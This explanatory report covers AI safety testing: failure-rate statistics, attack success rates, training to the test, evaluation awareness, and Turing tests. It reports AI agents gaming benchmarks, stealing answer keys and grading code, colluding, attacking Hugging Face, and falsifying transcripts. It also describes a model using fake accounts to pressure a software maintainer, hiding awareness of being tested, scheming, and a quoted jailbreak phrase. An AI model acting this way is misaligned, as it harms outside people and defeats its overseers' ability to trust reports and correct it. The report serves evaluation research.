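Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

A system that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 trials in a row about once in twenty attempts. So 300 clean trials can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is no more than one in a million would take about three million clean trials at the same confidence level.

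A 1% failure rate also becomes more serious when somebody can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Real tries are often not independent, as the prompt injections against Claude Fable 5 showed. Suppose one chatbot has a 1% chance of producing a forbidden answer to any request, while another always produces one for 1% of requests and never for the rest. A test with a single try per request would give both the same 1% failure rate on average. But someone who sends each request 100 times will get a forbidden answer to 63% of the requests from the first chatbot and 1% from the second.

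### Why attacks are not a random sample

The rule of three applies only if the test cases are a random sample of the uses the claim covers. A developer could roughly meet this condition by drawing 300 conversations at random from a trial with real users. If none contained a failure, the result would hold for similar users as long as they kept using the system in the same way.

Red-teamers, by contrast, choose unusual inputs on purpose, drop the ones that fail and build on the ones that almost work. So if Wren's red team fails 300 times, nobody can conclude that at most 1% of ordinary conversations will go wrong. The rate for ordinary users is probably much lower, since few of them are trying to break anything. But a criminal with a new trick could succeed close to 100% of the time, and the 300 failures are no evidence against that if none of the testers thought of the trick.

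The 300 failed attacks may not be separate pieces of evidence, either. If 250 of them were rewordings of one idea, they mainly show that the idea does not work. A red team's report is therefore easier to interpret if it describes the kinds of attack the team tried as well as the number of attempts.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three treats every clean trial alike, whether or not the system came close to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, describe a way to use the near misses. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal might get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and estimate it by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular one.

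They then look at how the worst prompts get worse as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, which is three-quarters of its earlier size. In their method, each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by about the same factor. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore have a probability of 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. (These numbers are invented. The method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test after a change of scale, and extends the line.)

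Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They had similar success predicting which instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though a model's behaviour may differ from its answers.

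The risk can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If prompt *i* has an elicitation probability of *p*_*i*, the chance of at least one harmful answer from *n* prompts is

1 − (1 − *p*_1)(1 − *p*_2)…(1 − *p*_*n*)

which approaches 1 when enough small probabilities accumulate.

Like the rule of three, the forecasts assume that the public will send the same kind of prompts as the testers did, but attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, whereas models in public use handle billions of requests a day. Still, a developer who runs 1,000 prompts without a failure learns much more from knowing how close each prompt came to causing one than from the count alone.

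A forecast doesn't show what a rare failure will look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic examples of a model's rare behaviour before release. It scores them on how often they produce the behaviour, how well they cover its different forms and how much computing they need. No earlier training method did better than a simple baseline, which samples the model until it has enough real examples and then trains a copy of the model on them. The baseline needs a lot of computing for the failures that people worry about most. If a behaviour occurs once in a million answers, collecting 100 examples takes about 100 million answers.

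### When two attack success rates can be compared

Developers often report attack success rates as evidence that a new model is safer than an old one or a competitor's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such comparisons: the two rates must describe the same sort of thing, and each must measure it accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition. Jailbreak researchers often make similarly mismatched comparisons.

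In one published case, a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. But the new method collected 392 answers to each request and used a program to pick the most promising, while the older method collected one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests, without any jailbreak, to a small version of Meta's Llama 2, which an earlier study had ranked among the safest models it tested. They sent each request 50 times, with the model set to answer very randomly. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies judged success slightly differently, but much of the jailbreak methods' success may have come from repetition.

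The requests can also be misleading. The set of 160 included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a company's rules would forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules if the model complied. A helpful answer to the others may have counted as a safety failure.

The judge, usually a program, is another source of error. Suppose testers make 100 attacks on each of two chatbots, and 50 truly succeed against each. On the first chatbot, the judge recognises 38 of the 50 successes and wrongly counts 8 failures as successes, so it reports a 46% success rate. On the second, it recognises 45 and wrongly counts 15, so it reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the first chatbot looks much safer. Other researchers had found that judges do err more on some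 models than others. They often misread one of Claude 2.1's ways of responding safely as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Judging errors matter most when real successes are rare. If 12 of 1,000 attacks on Wren truly succeed and a judge wrongly flags 2% of the failed attacks, the judge adds about 20 false successes, and the reported rate rises from 1.2% to 3.2%. A fair comparison between Wren and a rival would also require the same requests, number of tries and attacker effort for both. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

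They exempt red-teaming that aims only to find examples of failure, because it makes no claim about rates.

### Training to the test

A developer can also improve a test result by training the model on material that resembles the test. The developer may do this in good faith, because examples of the bad behaviour a test uncovers are an obvious starting point for correcting it. But the higher score may show only that the model has learned to handle those examples.

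Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. One test placed a model in fictional dilemmas and recorded whether it misbehaved. Training on similar cases raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

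Anyone who saw only the test scores could have mistaken the narrow training for a success. The audits could expose it because nobody had built the training around them. A good score on a safety test is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer says how closely the training resembled the test.

Wren's developer has the same problem with the fake bank email. After the red-teamer got Wren to write one, the team retrained it, and Wren now refuses that request and its close variants. To find out whether Wren has learned anything about fraud in general, someone who hasn't seen the training examples should try other frauds, such as a false invoice or a message from a supposed grandson in trouble. If Wren helps with those and the team trains it on them, the next check will need different frauds.

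## Models recognise tests and test agents cause real harm, 2025 to 2026

Testing Wren on new frauds will not help its developer much if Wren can tell that each request comes from a tester. Wren might refuse to write the false invoice for that reason, and then write one for a real customer. Every test of behaviour relies on the assumption that a system acts in use much as it acts under test. Testers cannot safely assume this of a language model because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise a test.

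Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, express the problem as a subtraction. If *P*_T is how often a model does something in test-like conditions, and *P*_D how often it does the same thing in conditions like ordinary use, the evaluation differential is

*P*_T − *P*_D

In their example, a model schemes, meaning that it covertly works against its developer's wishes, in 5% of test cases. The safety claim allows up to 10%, so the model passes. But if other experiments suggest that test-like conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the estimated rate in real use is 25%.

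One model might misbehave whenever a conversation looks real and never when it looks like a test, while another misbehaves half the time in both cases. On a set of prompts that is half test-like and half realistic, both models would misbehave 50% of the time. Running the test more often would not reveal the difference, so a tester has to report results for the two halves separately.

Some claims hold even if the model recognised the test. Wren's fake bank email, for example, still proves that Wren can write one. Claims that a behaviour is rare are much less reliable, especially if a model has a reason to hide the behaviour from testers.

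A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort its capability score. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed it was taking a benchmark because the questions were oddly specific. It identified the benchmark as BrowseComp, which tests web research, then found the answer key and used it. The score therefore partly measured skill at finding answer keys, which is a failure of construct validity.

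A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave no differently. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether a model can recognise a test, whether it says so and whether its behaviour changes.

### Can a model tell?

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked models which kind each record was. Most of their 20 questions asked this directly, but a few were indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone. Different models respond to different wordings, so the team tried every combination of up to five questions on a fifth of the records and kept the best combination for each model. A record's score is the share of those questions that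 the model answers with "evaluation".

The team summarised the scores with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. If two test records score 1.0 and 0.6, and two real ones score 0.8 and 0.2, the test record scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A question that mentions evaluations may lead a model to give every record a higher score, but if all the scores rise equally, their order and the AUROC stay the same.

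The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did best.

Some of the clues had nothing to do with testing. Every model rated real sessions as especially real when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies. The identity of the model that wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real sessions, when it should have explained none. Including many Claude sessions among the real records would therefore make models look better at spotting tests than they are. Li and colleagues correct for part of this effect.

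They treat their figures as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked probably won't notice one unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The real sessions also came from public sources and may not resemble the traffic a company sees.

Smaller models do worse at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports eight experiments on 37 models that anyone can download. On 500 chat records, 24 of the 37 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

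Much of this skill came from recognising the format of an exam question. The researchers also used 5,733 prompts in which some requests from real use looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. On these prompts, the best score fell to 0.622, and two of the better models dropped to about 0.5.

Testers can easily reword prompts, and in one experiment this made some models much worse at saying whether a prompt came from a test. But it did not remove that information from the models. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answers, was trained on the original wording and still scored 0.98 or more on the reworded prompts.

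### Does it say so?

Developers usually measure awareness by having another language model search the written reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a test". This count is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Britain's AISI. When asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. The rate of unprompted remarks about testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the same two models, so counting remarks alone would have suggested that awareness was falling.

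Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. A later Claude model remarked on being tested in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one alignment test. These rates come from different tests, so the difference between 26% and 9% is only weak evidence of how often models recognise a test without saying so.

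Such methods are hard to check because nobody has a record of when a model silently recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that print § whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but to keep printing §.

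The training mostly worked. When a prompt identified the model as a member of the fictional family, it printed the sign on more than 99% of questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, and in about 15% of real user conversations. When the prompt added that this was not an evaluation, the rate dropped below 1% on all 14 datasets tested. But the model printed the sign mainly on exam-like questions. It did so on only 5% of a standard set of harmful requests, and on 94% when the prompt said that it was under evaluation.

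The researchers then used three methods of reading internal activity to predict when the sign would appear. They built all three on the original model, so none used information about what the sign meant. At their best settings, the methods had median scores between 0.63 and 0.72 across four datasets, on the same scale as AUROC. On one dataset, none did measurably better than guessing.

Donnelly and colleagues tested only one specially trained model, and other methods may do better. But they think their set-up was easy, since the model relied on obvious cues and still printed a sign when it suspected a test. For now, neither written reasoning that doesn't mention a test nor a probe that detects no suspicion is good evidence that a model believed a test was real use.

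### Does its behaviour change?

In the robot-control study *SayDo* (Alt, November 2026), awareness seems at first to make a model safer. *SayDo* had six models direct a robot in a laboratory or a family kitchen. Each instruction was innocent, but something in the scene made it dangerous. In one task, a person asks the robot to clear away a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The models did eleven such tasks in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm.

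The models acted unsafely in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of simulator episodes. The whole increase came from the three models with downloadable weights. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 2% to 80%. Testing it only in chat would have greatly understated how often it acted unsafely, even if test recognition had played no part.

It did often suspect one, however. DeepSeek's reasoning showed suspicion in 255 of 660 dangerous episodes, and it acted unsafely in 24% of those, against 39% of the rest. The other two downloadable models showed gaps in the same direction. But both the suspicion and the unsafe acts depended heavily on the setting:

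| Setting | DeepSeek suspected a test | DeepSeek acted unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about an imagined robot | 61% | 2% |
| Chat in the role of the robot | 43% | 1% |
| Camera image | 33% | 21% |
| Written plan of commands | 57% | 49% |
| Step-by-step control, text only | 9% | 48% |
| Step-by-step control, simulated arm | 29% | 80% |

DeepSeek was most suspicious in the first chat setting, where it almost never acted unsafely. Even if suspicion had made no difference within any setting, the mix of settings would have produced unsafe rates of about 28% with suspicion and 37% without, a difference roughly two-thirds the size of the observed gap. The rest might be a real effect of awareness, or it might come from the tasks. Attention could also explain it, since a model that examines a scene closely may notice both the danger and the signs that the scene is artificial.

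In one episode, suspecting a test seems to have pushed DeepSeek towards a harmful act. The model recognised that mixing bleach with hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but it suspected that the situation was simulated, reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and went ahead with the pour.

To show that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness and hold everything else constant. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research did this in 2025 by editing a model's written reasoning. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being tested, and less common when they inserted them. The same project had trained models not to scheme, but this training also made them more aware of their situation, so part of the resulting drop in scheming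 may have come from the models recognising tests better.

Nayan and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes test-like from real-looking prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They then strengthened or reversed this pattern while the model responded to 200 harmful requests. Surprisingly, pushing the model towards "evaluation" raised the share of requests that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it towards "deployment" lowered the share by the same amount. Random patterns of the same strength had no such effect.

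They also tested whether 35 models responded differently when the prompt described the situation in different ways. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests as originally worded. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording showed a statistically significant effect.

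Other experiments have found very little effect. In 2026 work cited by Donnelly and colleagues, Amelie Knecht and two co-authors added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of several open models, and the models' answers changed slightly at most.

These results do not necessarily conflict. The OpenAI and Apollo experiments measured covert actions, which a model has an obvious reason to hide from a tester, but it has no such reason to hide many ordinary answers. Deleting a remark may also leave the model's unspoken awareness in place, in which case its behaviour should change little. What the model thinks the test is for probably matters too. If it believes someone is grading its skill, it has a reason to finish the task, as DeepSeek did with the bleach, but if it believes someone is checking its caution, it has a reason to refuse. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) classifies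 a model's remarks by which of these it thinks is being tested, and its subtitle gives the finding, "Capabilities Framing Predicts Compliance".

A tester therefore can't use a measure of a model's awareness to correct its safety score. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures connected with awareness across their models and found only one significant correlation among the fifteen pairs. Models that were better at recognising tests tended to change their behaviour less when the researchers reworded harmful requests. This correlation was strong (−0.79) and the opposite of what the simplest version of the worry would suggest.

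Evaluation awareness is one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release results do not reliably predict what a system will do after release. The mixed experimental results are a good reason to accept the report's judgement. The effect of evaluation awareness varies with the model, the behaviour and the wording, and sometimes changes direction, which makes it hard for testers to allow for.

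### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 some agents that had recognised they were in a test behaved far worse than their testers expected. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The company started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some were based on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased model known for its persistence.

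Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness could not be exploited. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered each other. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

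METR judged that the agents broke into another company's systems mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to produce the hidden strings. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

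The agents were well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked their own tasks in experiments to gather information for the group. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. They also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The plainest lesson for test designers is to check that every task has a solution. An impossible task is useless for measuring skill, and here it gave agents a reason to cheat. The agents also shared discoveries, which makes error bars on benchmark scores unreliable, because these are calculated on the assumption that runs are independent. Falsified transcripts are a worse problem, because testers use transcripts to find out what happened, and a few small, well-placed changes could hide a serious failure.

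METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Each was so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also says it worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting, but it stands by its findings.

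On 19 July, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*. Whatever OpenAI had done by then to contain its agents was not enough. The investigation did not cover this later incident.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", invited METR to investigate and published its own report. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address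 the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

AISI had its own incident in the same month. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a machine on which an agent was attempting a simulated hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

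In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then made fake accounts and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

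AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so nothing had escaped. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the agents' full capability. Both were common practice. The institute admits that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models that had had alignment training.

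Faulty tasks also contributed. In some runs, the agent went beyond the permitted scope after a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within it. But some agents exceeded the scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it, and nobody had set up a monitor for the test. The nine runs by Mythos 5 can't be treated as independent failures, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

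AISI could not be certain when, or whether, the agent understood that its targets were real. A model that believes it is in a simulation might attack a real person without intending harm. Something similar may have happened in four other incidents, all in hacking tests built by one of Anthropic's evaluation partners. Anthropic says the testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The company then searched its records for similar cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan, and the search found no others as serious.

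AISI later replayed its scenario to find out how much such a misunderstanding could explain, and published the results on 23 October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

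The replay makes it hard to explain the attack as an innocent mistake, but does not rule one out, since a model can read that a person is real and assume the statement is part of the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have made the models better behaved or better at recognising this kind of scenario, and the replay alone cannot show which.

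### Making tests realistic without letting them out

After the incident, AISI announced several changes. Its testers will restrict what agents can reach from a hacking test and will have to justify any internet access. Monitors will watch each test live and be able to block an action, and staff will check that every task has a legitimate solution. AISI now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may go beyond its assignment, and to limit in advance what it could do if it did.

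These changes should make tests safer, but they may also make them easier for models to recognise. A real attacker can use the whole internet, so a model that finds most of it missing has some evidence that it is in a test. AISI says it wants to keep its tests as realistic as they need to be, but it has not yet shown how realistic they will be after the changes.

Testers have other ways of making a test look ordinary. In early versions of the robot study, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard straight away, so Alt put one or two routine jobs before each dangerous one. DeepSeek still suspected a test in 29% of its dangerous episodes in the simulator. OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025 that testers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. Nearly all of the text is then genuine, and the test can't harm anything outside the conversation.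 But Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote the original replies still affected the judgements after they replaced the last nine messages. The method is also less suited to agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its last action did. Testers have to simulate the results or let the agent act for real.

Telling an agent that its environment is simulated, as in the four Anthropic incidents, is probably the worst compromise. This reveals the test, which weakens any conclusion about ordinary use. It may also remove a reason for caution, which matters a great deal if the testers are wrong about whether the agent is connected to the internet.

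## AI passes the Turing test, and how far the comparison goes, 2025 to 2026

A Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person when it tries, so testers can tell the machine that it is playing the game. Language models have now passed in a controlled experiment, which Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe as the first time a machine has done so. The two cognitive scientists released their main results in 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the full study in May 2026.

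### A thousand five-minute games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the hidden human. The interrogator used a split screen that looked like a messaging app to write to a person on one side and a machine on the other. After up to five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the human. The median game had eight messages.

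The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa 3.1 and Weizenbaum's ELIZA. Each language model had a short prompt that explained the game and told it to convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also supplied recent news and things the human players would know, such as how much the study paid. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had a longer prompt that also told them to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

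This is how often interrogators chose the machine as the human:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators can't tell the machine from the person, the machine should win about half the games. But it would also win about half if they clicked at random, so the experiment included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators picked the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. Some who thought ELIZA was the human said it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

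GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games. Random clicking would practically never produce that result, so it needs no such check. Interrogators found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the actual people.

Whether GPT-4.5 passed without the persona depends on the scoring rule. Interrogators identified it correctly in 64% of those games, within the 70% limit that Turing predicted. It failed the stricter rule, that interrogators do no better than chance, among the undergraduates, where they did significantly better. With the persona it passed by both rules. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, take Turing's real criterion to be the comparison with a man imitating a woman. The San Diego experiment had no such games, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4.5 passed by that rule.

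### Half the score came from the prompt

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. Without it, the model did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Capability testers call this kind of prompting elicitation, and a tester who had used only the short prompt would have badly underestimated the model's ability. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven language models in an earlier exploratory study and kept the best combinations.

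The model failed the test without a prompt giving it a persona, so a sceptic could say that the researchers passed and the model only followed their script. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the persona into the model and get the same behaviour with no prompt. They do think the failure is informative. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen's reading is that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. This distinction hardly matters to anyone worried about fraud, since a fraudster can write a prompt too.

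The persona may also have made the task easier. A shy teenager has an excuse for short, vague answers, much as paranoia excused Parry's changes of subject and "whimsical conversation" excused Weintraub's program. Jones and Bergen respond that tricks of style can't be the whole explanation, because the interrogator always had a real person to compare it with. They concede that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

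### Gibberish and jailbreaks

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least useful for identifying the AI. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so much text about being in love, or feeling the wind on one's face, that they can easily imitate such experiences.

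The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or used a common jailbreak phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions". Red-teamers use similar tactics. Weintraub had recommended gibberish for exposing his own program in 1991, although the Loebner contest's rules prohibited it. These tactics were rare in San Diego, and it isn't clear whether they worked or whether the people who thought of them were better interrogators anyway. Assigning tactics to interrogators at random could separate these explanations.

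*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person chats with the machine and has no reason to doubt it, and "aggressive probing", in which an expert tries to expose it. Rapaport argues that there are many Turing tests, with different judges, rather than a single one for a model to pass. The San Diego games fall somewhere between Dennett's two kinds, since the interrogators knew that one player was a machine but were not experts and mostly chatted.

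A Finnish experiment looked more closely at which cues mislead people. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people each question a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. After every answer, the judges made a guess and gave a reason. The researchers scored the guesses with an identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio would be 1 for perfect judges and about 0 for random guessing. When judges relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, it was −0.35, which is worse than chance. One judge took a missing comma and a slangy word form as signs of a person. When judges used what they knew about the weaknesses of language models, the ratio was 0.29, just short of statistical significance. They based 58 judgments on language and 24 on technical knowledge.

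### More time, another language and speech

Five minutes is short, and in earlier three-party tests of older models people had detected the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another 396 games with 205 new participants, each game lasting fifteen minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5 and kept the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time helped people reject ELIZA but didn't help them identify the language models. Games lasting an hour or a week might help. None of the participants was an expert or had practised with feedback.

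Segersven and Henttonen had expected ChatGPT to fail in Finland. It was presumably trained on much less Finnish than English, and written Finnish is quite different from everyday speech. To keep their own prompt-writing skill from affecting the result, they gave the model the same description of the game that the human players got and had it write its own role prompt. Of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The ratio was 0.03, and the model passed under the rule the researchers had set in advance.

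That rule counts the model as passing if the judges don't do significantly better or worse than chance, which is easier to achieve in a small experiment. With 36 judges, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so the judges may have had some skill that the experiment was too small to detect. In the San Diego figures, for example, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of its 76 games against Prolific interrogators, which is not significantly below half. If it had won 42% of 760 games, the shortfall would have been significant and it would clearly have failed.

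People are harder to fool in speech than in text. In the speech-to-speech study *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified dialogues correctly about 73% of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%. The passes of 2025 and 2026 are therefore good evidence about text conversations, but not about phone calls.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran a much broader comparison, with 37 AI systems, 1,916 human judges and 72,191 tests. The tasks included writing captions, associating words and predicting where a person would look in a picture. Most judges saw a single response or a finished conversation and could not ask questions. In the only live version, judges who questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo told them apart every time, but they could not do this with a version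 of LLaMa 3 that had its safeguards turned off.

Simple AI judges outperformed people in these tests. The researchers had trained most of the AI judges on labelled examples but had given the human judges no training. That difference does not explain the whole lead. In a further experiment, the researchers gave people feedback and retrained an AI judge on only as many examples as the people saw. People then did better than the AI judge on colour estimation, but the AI judge still did better on detecting objects and on predicting where a person would look. How well a system imitated people barely correlated with its scores on conventional performance measures, so developers need to test directly whether a model can pass for a person rather than rely on a leaderboard.

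### Three kinds of test side by side

The comparison in this part and the later use of Block's and Shieber's arguments are this report's own reasoning about how the tests work, not findings of the studies.

| | Turing test | Benchmark | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Whatever the interrogator thinks of | Fixed in advance | Whatever the attacker thinks of |
| Standard | A person in the same game | A stated task | A stated harm |
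| Good result for the developer | Interrogators can't pick out the machine | A high score, or a low one on a dangerous task | Attackers find no failure |
| One bad answer | Lowers an average | Lowers an average | Is a finding in itself |
| Pretending to be human | Required | Rarely matters | Usually a failure |

All three tests judge a system by what it does, so outsiders can usually run them without knowing anything about the system's weights. Relying on behaviour also leaves the tests open to Block's objection that very different processes can produce the same behaviour.

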